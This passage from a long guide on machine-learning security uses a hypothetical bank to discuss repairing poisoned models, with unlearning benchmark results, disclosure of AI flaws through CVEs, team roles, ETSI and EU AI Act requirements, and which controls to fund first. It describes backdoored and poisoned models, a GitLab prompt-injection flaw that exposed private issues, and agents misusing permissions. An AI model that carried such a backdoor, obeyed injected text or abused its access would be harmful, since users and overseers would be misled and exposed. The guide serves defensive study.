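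A rollback also leaves the data unchanged. If automatic retraining is still running, the pipeline will train the next version on the same labels and deploy it, so the engineer stops retraining first.

### The cost of each repair

Retraining without the poisoned records is the most reliable repair if the bank can identify all of them. Fine-tuning on clean records may overwrite the bad behaviour. Machine unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if chosen records had never been in its training set. Some reverse the training steps for those records, and others weaken the weights most important to them. Pruning neurons is another option when the bank knows about a backdoor but not its source.

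*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) compares the computation needed by several methods of repairing poisoned image classifiers. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens weights, needed about 6% as much computation as retraining. Further training on clean data needed about 25%, and other methods needed about 27% to 70%.

The time SSD saves depends on how long training takes. If the fraud classifier retrains in three hours, SSD would take about 11 minutes, but the bank would still spend days cleaning data and testing, so it gains almost nothing by avoiding retraining. For a language model that took 30 days to train, SSD would take less than two days at 0.06 of the retraining time, and the temptation to avoid retraining is much greater.

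These figures leave out the work of finding the bad records, and finding only some of them may be of little use. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the researchers manipulated 1 per cent of a training set, then removed 80 per cent of the manipulated records and retrained, but the harm remained. The records left in made up 0.2 per cent of the original training set, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's photograph classifier began learning a backdoor at only 0.006 per cent. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) also treats missed records as the central problem, because a new model trained on leftover poison learns the trigger.

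Unlearning sometimes does better than retraining here. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SSD removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10 per cent of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. *Delta-Influence* (2024) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a prediction. A bank that knows of one wrongly approved payment could use these estimates to look for the training records responsible.

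### Evidence that unlearning fails

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough test, evaluated eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method was given the exact set of poisoned records and could use up to 10 per cent of the original training computation. The tests used an image classifier trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on film reviews.

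One attack aimed to lower the classifier's accuracy on all photographs. The table shows accuracy after several repairs. All of them except retraining had the full 10 per cent allowance.

| Repair | 750 poisoned photographs | 1,250 poisoned photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on clean photographs | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to disagree with the original on poisoned records | 85.5% | 84.2% |
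| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training steps for the poisoned photographs | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Full retraining without the poisoned photographs | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Simple further training did nearly as well as full retraining, but three of the methods did more damage than the attack. A score of 10 per cent is no better than guessing among ten classes. SCRUB recovered between half and three quarters of the lost accuracy in Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, so their statement that it failed completely against this attack seems too harsh.

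Further training did much worse against targeted attacks, which make the model misclassify chosen inputs while barely changing its overall accuracy. Reversing the training steps reduced this kind of poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. No method matched retraining across the different attacks and models, so a method's success on one problem is weak evidence that it will work on another.

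A common audit would have missed many of these failures. Researchers often check unlearning with a membership test, and most of the methods appeared to pass. Pawelczyk and colleagues built a more sensitive test by adding random noise ξ to some training inputs and keeping a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they computed for each input

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input, ε is the standard deviation of the noise, and ⟨g, ξ⟩ measures how closely the two line up. If the model has no trace of the noise, the values of I average zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 marked records, an average of 0.1 would already be more than three standard errors above zero. None of the methods removed every trace. A bank that wants to rely on unlearning could plant such marks before training and use them to test its tool.

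The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned records moved the weights much further than the same number of clean records did, so undoing that change takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned records moved the weights in directions that training on clean records hardly affects. Both explanations come from experiments on simple models, and large networks may behave in more complicated ways.

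Later results partly conflict with this. In *MUBox* (2025), most methods neutralised a backdoor in an image classifier and kept its accuracy high, although five did not. The attack poisoned 5,000 of the photographs by adding a small visible patch and changing their labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues made subtler changes to fewer photographs. Simple patches are probably easier to unlearn, which would also fit the SSD result, but a serious attacker has little reason to use them. *MUBox* warns that success varies with the type of attack and its settings.

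More recent papers mostly support the pessimistic view. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and describes poisoning as an especially informative test because the harm lies in the model's behaviour. A model can stop repeating a record but still act on what it learned from that record. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models can still be distinguished from retrained ones on slightly altered inputs, even when all the data was clean.

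Attackers can also exploit unlearning when customers are able to request it. Privacy laws let people ask a company to delete their data, and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out that such requests can be part of an attack. It also found that unlearning could seriously degrade a model even without an elaborate attack. In *Hard to Forget* (2021), users contributed records designed to make their later removal slow and computationally intensive. The bank should limit the number of removals between full retraining runs and test the model after each batch.

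Retraining is clearly the better repair for the fraud classifier. For a large language model, unlearning may reduce the harm while the developer prepares a replacement. Until the replacement is ready, the bank should keep the assistant's permissions restricted and assume that the backdoor is still there.

### Reporting a weakness in a model

If the bank finds a backdoor in a downloaded model, other users need to know. Conventional software has a well-established process for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier, who prepares a patch, and they publish the details together. The flaw usually gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, and the record lists the affected versions so that users can check whether they need the patch.

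Some flaws in AI products can be fixed with a software release. A record reproduced in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, describes a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue. The record lists versions from 16.0 onward as affected, with fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. It classifies the flaw as CWE-1427, a category for applications that put untrusted text into a language model's prompt without adequate protection. GitLab could fix its product even though, as CIRCL's *CWE 1427* notes, language models often can't recognise malicious instructions.

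A weakness in a model's weights is harder to fit into this system. *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Suppose a harmful request succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts before retraining and 1 of 100 afterwards. The model's developer can report that the rate fell, but can't declare the flaw fixed the way a software supplier could.

In October 2025, a CVE working group had a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVE identifiers. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group believed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security vendor Zafran, describes an early conclusion of the group that a prompt generally would not qualify if it merely gets past a filter, but could if it exposes personal data or hidden functions.

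NVIDIA takes a similar position. If a model file runs malicious code when it loads, NVIDIA would assign the CVE identifier to the software that loaded the file. If a prompt gets past a model's restrictions, it blames the application for failing to detect or limit it. This position benefits NVIDIA as a publisher of models, though it also publishes frameworks that would receive some of the identifiers. NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately backdoored models, which it accepts may warrant CVE-style tracking because the poisoned weights are a specific, identifiable file.

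Anyone who fine-tunes a backdoored model creates weights with a new hash and possibly the same backdoor. These users would have to get a clean base model and repeat their fine-tuning, whereas a software supplier can send its customers a small patch. A warning that lists only the original hash won't cover their versions, so they need a bill of materials that records the model they started from.

In 2026 the CVE programme has also turned its attention to AI tools that find flaws in software and the growing number of reports they produce. CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026) records a forum on this subject with more than 700 people registered. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has called for AI companies to take a bigger part in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

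Separate databases cover some of the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) assigns its own identifiers to weaknesses in models, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023. By comparison, Infosecurity Magazine reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025 alone. A bank that finds no AVID entry for a model it downloaded therefore has little evidence that the model is free of weaknesses.

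The bank may not find anyone to report the problem to. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Where a channel exists, its rules may not cover model behaviour. The bank should still send the publisher the hash of the weights, the trigger, the settings it used, and the number of attempts and how many succeeded, since a single example may not work when the publisher tries it. If the publisher doesn't respond, the bank can report the model to the hub that hosts it.

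## Standards, adoption and where to spend first

When the bank discovers a poisoned dataset, one engineer leads the response. Everyday controls are harder to assign because a data engineer, a data scientist or a security specialist could check a training record. Published descriptions of MLSecOps teams differ on who should do this work, and laws and standards assign only some of these responsibilities.

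### Who does the work

Zhang and colleagues describe eight roles. A business stakeholder sets the security policy, often with outside experts, and a solution architect models the threats and designs the system. Data engineers prepare the data, data scientists train the model, and software and DevOps engineers build the automated pipeline. An MLOps engineer coordinates these four roles. The SecMLOps engineer tests and monitors security and leads incident response.

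OpenSSF assigns its own roles to the nine lifecycle stages. The table groups some stages so that the two schemes can be compared.

| Work | Zhang and colleagues | OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Business stakeholder, solution architect | Product security engineer, solution architect, MLOps engineer |
| Preparing data | Data engineer | Product security engineer, data engineer |
| Experiments | Data scientist | Product security engineer, data scientist |
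| Building and testing the pipeline | Data scientist, software engineer, DevOps engineer | Product security engineer, data scientist, software developer, test engineer |
| Retraining, serving and monitoring | MLOps engineer, SecMLOps engineer | Product security engineer, MLOps engineer |

The main difference is that OpenSSF's scheme puts a security specialist at every stage, while Zhang and colleagues' SecMLOps engineer works mostly after deployment, although the role formally covers the whole lifecycle. Before deployment, the data engineer has to recognise an attack on incoming data. OpenSSF's scheme is safer but needs more staff. A bank with six models and one security engineer would have 54 stages to cover, so the engineer could probably only set the rules for most of them and review exceptions.

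The paper by Zhang and colleagues is also unclear about who needs to understand attacks on models. According to the text, data scientists should specialise in adversarial machine learning and data engineers should know how attackers tamper with incoming data. The summary table instead lists adversarial machine learning for the data engineer and secure data ingestion for the data scientist. The table probably has two entries swapped by mistake, but a company that copied it would train the wrong people.

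Ownership is least clear at the point where new data enters continuous training. OpenSSF lists data poisoning as a threat at this stage but assigns only the security engineer and the MLOps engineer to it, not the data engineer, who knows what the records should look like. OpenSSF also describes a data governance analyst, who checks that data use follows privacy law and company policy but can see little of what happens to data inside a pipeline. This analyst doesn't appear at any of the nine stages.

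The Cloud Security Alliance has the opposite problem, because three of its teams share responsibility for the same data. Security engineers protect training data and defend against poisoning. Data and compliance teams look after its quality and security, and a privacy team handles personal information. The Alliance has left a fuller account of security roles to a later paper.

Suppose the bank's monthly file of purchased payments arrives on the evening of a retraining run, and the share labelled as fraud has fallen from 20 to 14 per cent. The data engineer finds that every record has a valid format, and the security engineer finds no sign of an intrusion. The MLOps engineer sees a training job waiting for data and starts it, so the bank trains on a suspicious file even though all three did their jobs.

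Zhang and colleagues' rule that a data engineer and a security engineer must both review quarantined data would help, but it doesn't say who decides if they disagree. A simple solution is to name one person for each data source who must approve each batch before the pipeline trains on it. If that person doesn't approve a batch in time, the pipeline trains without it.

### The European standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, calls a similar role the Data Custodian. The Data Custodian controls permissions for data and is responsible for its integrity. The standard also assigns duties to Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators, who deploy and maintain one. One company can hold all three roles.

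The standard, EN 304 223, contains 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption doesn't make it law, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A bank would therefore follow the standard voluntarily or because a customer's contract required it.

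ETSI requires companies to analyse threats to their systems ("shall"), but only recommends that they include data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in that analysis ("should"). It defines model inversion as inferring sensitive information about training data from a model's outputs, which is broad enough to include membership inference. Its term for manipulated inputs is "adversarial attack".

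The standard requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release and to keep an audit trail of their models, datasets and prompts. They must also document where public training data came from, and the record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. The reason given is that poisoned data will probably be discovered "after training (if at all)". Like the bank's lineage records, this documentation helps a developer trace bad data afterwards.

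Other requirements are too vague to test. ETSI says that Developers and System Operators shall design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but gives no attack strength or pass mark. Even the best hardened models misclassify some attacked images, so nobody could meet this requirement literally. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will remain at higher risk despite the controls. An auditor therefore has to decide how much resistance is enough. Auditors can look for that detail in TS 104 216, ETSI's companion specification on assessing conformity.

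### The AI Act and its new dates

*Article 15* of the EU's binding AI Act sets cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. The article doesn't name model inversion, which would come under the broader term "confidentiality attacks". The wording on poisoning in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu hasn't changed since the Act was amended this summer.

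No company has to comply with Article 15 yet, because the amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex sets a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For machinery, the Commission has to put matching requirements into a separate regulation by the same date.

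The bank's fraud classifier will probably never have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act counts credit assessment as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank also used a model to decide who gets a loan, that model would count as high-risk.

A loan model already in use on 2 December 2027 would be exempt until its design changed significantly. That wording suits conventional software better than continuously trained models, because it isn't clear whether monthly retraining counts as a design change. A bank that relied on the exemption would take a legal risk with every new version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

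Two other provisions of Article 15 matter for retrained models. Systems that keep learning after release must limit the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs. This risk arises when the fraud classifier blocks payments, or when a loan model rejects an applicant who would have repaid. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. This requirement may not cover a dishonest labelling contractor, because he has permission to write labels, but the article's later reference to data poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties.

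Like the standard, the law does not define precisely how much protection is enough. It requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Without agreed measures, two auditors could judge the same model differently, as the release policy for the pedestrian detector showed. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models. They want the legal terms to match those used in machine learning research.

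In the United States, NIST's comparable guidance is voluntary. SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adapts NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI. NIST wrote it for version 1.1 of the framework, so a company that has moved to Booth and colleagues' version 1.2 needs to check that the guidance still matches. NIST has also been working on overlays, which adjust its general security controls for particular kinds of AI system.

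### What practitioners recommend and what they do

Standards describe what companies ought to do, but there is much less evidence of what they actually do. Calefato and colleagues compiled 15 risks and 27 recommended practices under eight themes from 13 sources. They started with 60 promising search results and found no further academic papers by following up references. They conclude that knowledge of the subject may still be at an early stage.

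The results list the sources behind each item, so readers can compare the risks practitioners mention with the remedies they suggest. Nine of the 13 sources recommend monitoring models and pipelines, six recommend access control with activity logs, and five recommend encryption. Seven mention manipulated inputs as a risk, but only two recommend adversarial training. Six mention data poisoning, but only one recommends keeping records of where data came from. One recommends signing models. Practitioners seem to know about the newer attacks but mostly recommend the controls they already use.

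The pattern isn't entirely consistent, since scanning dependencies for known vulnerabilities, a basic conventional control, also appears in only one source. The sample of 13 sources is very small, two of them have nearly identical titles, and at least one is from a company that sells testing products.

The categories also rely on older ideas. Calefato and colleagues place data poisoning under authentication and authorisation, and manipulated inputs under network security. Better passwords would not stop the fraud ring, because it uses its own accounts.

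A literature review also can't show whether anyone follows the advice. Counting what organisations publish gives some direct evidence. For example, ETSI requires a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which is one of the easiest requirements in the standard to meet. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that over a third of the vendors in its sample had no reporting channel, so those vendors would fail this requirement.

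Lack of training may be part of the reason. OpenSSF writes that data scientists and machine learning engineers know much less about security on average than conventional software developers. It cites a 2024 security education survey from its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation, and has some interest in the finding because it wants to extend security training to these groups. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly says data scientists often have little experience building software for live use. If this is right, a bank could gain a lot from teaching its data scientists ordinary secure coding before teaching them about gradient-based attacks.

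### Should conventional controls come first?

Practitioners disagree about how much to spend on defending models against attack. Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, makes the case for conventional controls in an August 2026 Help Net Security interview, *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*. He says that most active supply chain incidents hit developers' ordinary tools and public package repositories. In his view, altered model weights are a real threat but still appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations.

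His example is the Phantom Raven campaign. AI coding tools sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. The attackers collect these invented names and publish malware under them, and a developer or an AI agent then installs it. The attack depends on a language model's mistakes, but the bank can stop it with a conventional control, such as a list of approved packages.

Lee says a company that can pay for only one project should choose segmentation, which means dividing the network so that a compromised machine can't reach other systems. He argues that this limits the damage from attacks nobody has predicted. He would copy chip designers, who keep each project in its own closed environment and control what leaves it, but he considers physically separate networks a waste of money for most software companies. He concedes that segmentation takes time to plan, and that a company facing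 an audit may have to buy monitoring for its AI tools first.

Lee's company sells network security, so he has a commercial interest in this answer, and he gives no incident figures. The public record still broadly supports him. Of seven well-known incidents, five began with ordinary weaknesses: weak authentication in ShadowRay, an exposed token at LiteLLM, malicious code in model files on Hugging Face, a script in the fake privacy filter, and a dataset that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers. The other two, the Chinese tax fraud that got past a face check and DeepSeek's alleged copying of OpenAI's models, were attacks on models themselves. None of the seven involved poisoned training data.

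The seven cases are not a random sample, and the record is biased towards attacks that people notice. The opposing view is that attacks on models are hard to detect and expensive to undo, so waiting for incidents is a mistake. Many companies know how to find the traces left by malware that sends credentials to an unfamiliar server, but a poisoned model may only make a few more errors.

A short calculation shows how little the absence of known poisonings proves. If investigators discover and publish each poisoning with probability d, and N have happened, the chance that the public knows of none is

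(1 − d)^N.

If d is 5 per cent, this chance is about 36 per cent after 20 poisonings and about 5 per cent after 58. If d were 50 per cent, it would fall to about 3 per cent after only five. Nobody knows d, but the available detection methods are weak, which suggests that it is low. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

The difficulty of repair also partly supports the opposing view. A company can replace stolen credentials within days, but after a poisoning it has to find the bad records, and missing some of them can leave the harm in place. Some conventional attacks are just as hard to reverse, however, since the bank can't undo the theft of customer records once an intruder has copied them.

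Suppose the bank can pay for one project, and that the benefit of a project is

B = p · c · r,

where p is the yearly probability of an attack, c its cost and r the share of that cost the project would prevent. If stolen credentials have a 10 per cent chance of causing a 2 million dollar loss and segmentation would prevent half of it, B is 100,000 dollars a year. Suppose that a poisoning would cost 5 million dollars and that data checks would prevent 30 per cent of it. At a probability of 1 per cent, the checks save only 15,000 dollars a year. They become the better project if the probability is above about 7 per cent. All these figures are invented, but the calculation shows that the dispute is mostly about p, which nobody has measured for poisoning.

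The two sides also overlap, because protecting credentials also protects models and training data, as Hawkins and Thompson's scenarios showed. A company with weak passwords and shared accounts would waste most of the money it spent on a backdoor scanner. For most companies, conventional controls should therefore come first.

There are two exceptions, the source of each training record and the hash of each downloaded file. This information is easy to keep now but impossible to recreate later. A bank that waits until its first poisoning attack to record it will be unable to investigate that attack, so it should start immediately, whichever side of the dispute is right.

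The other exception is a model that people have a reason to deceive, such as a fraud classifier, spam filter or malware detector. Attackers manipulate the inputs to these models every day and earn money when they succeed. The bank can estimate p from disputed payments, which show how many frauds got through. Testing the fraud classifier against the changes thieves actually make should be among the bank's first controls. A model that forecasts how much cash to put in each machine has no such attackers, so the same test could wait for years.

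### First controls for three ways of using a model

Where a company should start also depends on how much of the model it controls. It may send requests to another company's model, fine-tune a downloaded one or train its own. A bank could easily do all three, so it should choose a starting point for each system separately.

| | Calls an outside model | Fine-tunes a downloaded model | Trains its own model |
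|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Assistant that uses a supplier's online service | Assistant adapted to the bank's customer chats | Fraud classifier |
| What the bank can't inspect | The weights and training data | The original training data | Whether outside labels are true |
| First conventional controls | Narrow permissions, protected access keys, activity logs | The same, plus isolation when opening downloaded files | Strict limits on who can edit data and labels |
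| First added controls | Its own attack tests, repeated after updates | Signature and hash checks, review of the fine-tuning data | Source records, limits per account, delayed use of new data |
| What can usually wait | Written questions about the supplier's training methods | Backdoor scans, if the assistant has few permissions | Certified defences, unlearning tools |

A bank whose assistant calls an outside model can't scan the weights or train the model to resist attacks, so it should begin by controlling what the assistant can do. ETSI requires that a system get only the permissions it needs on other systems. In the Help Net Security interview, Lee argues that this isn't enough for agents, because an agent can misuse permissions it legitimately has. Five years ago he believed in managing privileges, but he now puts more trust in limiting which systems an agent can send traffic to. The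 bank can do both by letting the assistant read only one customer's records and blocking its traffic to every outside address except the model supplier's.

The supplier may also change the model at any time, so the bank could run the same 300 attacks every week and compare the results. If the assistant resists 285 of them one week and 262 the next, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and the bank should find out what changed. ETSI recommends that Developers offer fixed versions and early access to new ones. The bank should ask for both in its contract, because if it can only test after an update, customers may meet a problem before the bank finds it.

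Some companies host a model themselves for security. This keeps their data away from the supplier but, as Lee points out, does not restrict what an agent can do on the company's own network. The company also becomes responsible for updating the software, watching for abuse and testing the model. A small company without security staff may well be safer with an outside service.

A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model takes on more duties, because adapting the model makes it a Developer as well as a System Operator under ETSI's definitions. It should check the model's signature, prefer a weights-only format and keep the hash of the original before it does anything more advanced. It also has to run its own evaluations, because ETSI requires companies to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

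The fine-tuning data deserves early attention, since Souly and colleagues planted their most dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning. It is also small enough for people to read. If the bank uses 5,000 customer chats and a reviewer spends a minute on each, the review takes about 83 hours, or two weeks for one person. The reviewer can remove account numbers and addresses at the same time, which reduces the personal data the assistant can later reveal.

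If the bank trains its own model, it should spend most of its early budget on protecting the data. For the fraud classifier, it would start by limiting who can change records and labels, and storing the source of every record. It should also keep every version of the training set. At one kilobyte per payment, two million payments take up 2 gigabytes, so five years of monthly copies need about 120 gigabytes, which costs very little to store. Complying with privacy law costs more, because customers may have a right to have their data deleted, and the bank then has to find it in every copy.

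Limits on each account and a delay before new payments enter the training set can follow soon, since they need only modest changes to the pipeline. Tests with altered payments come next. Private training and adversarial training should wait until the bank has measured how much its classifier leaks and how easily thieves get past it, because both can make the classifier less accurate.

The order is different for a company that trains large language models for others to use. Its training runs last weeks, so it can't quickly retrain to correct a mistake, and a single backdoor could spread to thousands of customers' products. It has reason to pay for data filtering, poisoning tests and signed releases before it has had an incident. Its customers can't do most of this work because they never see the training data.
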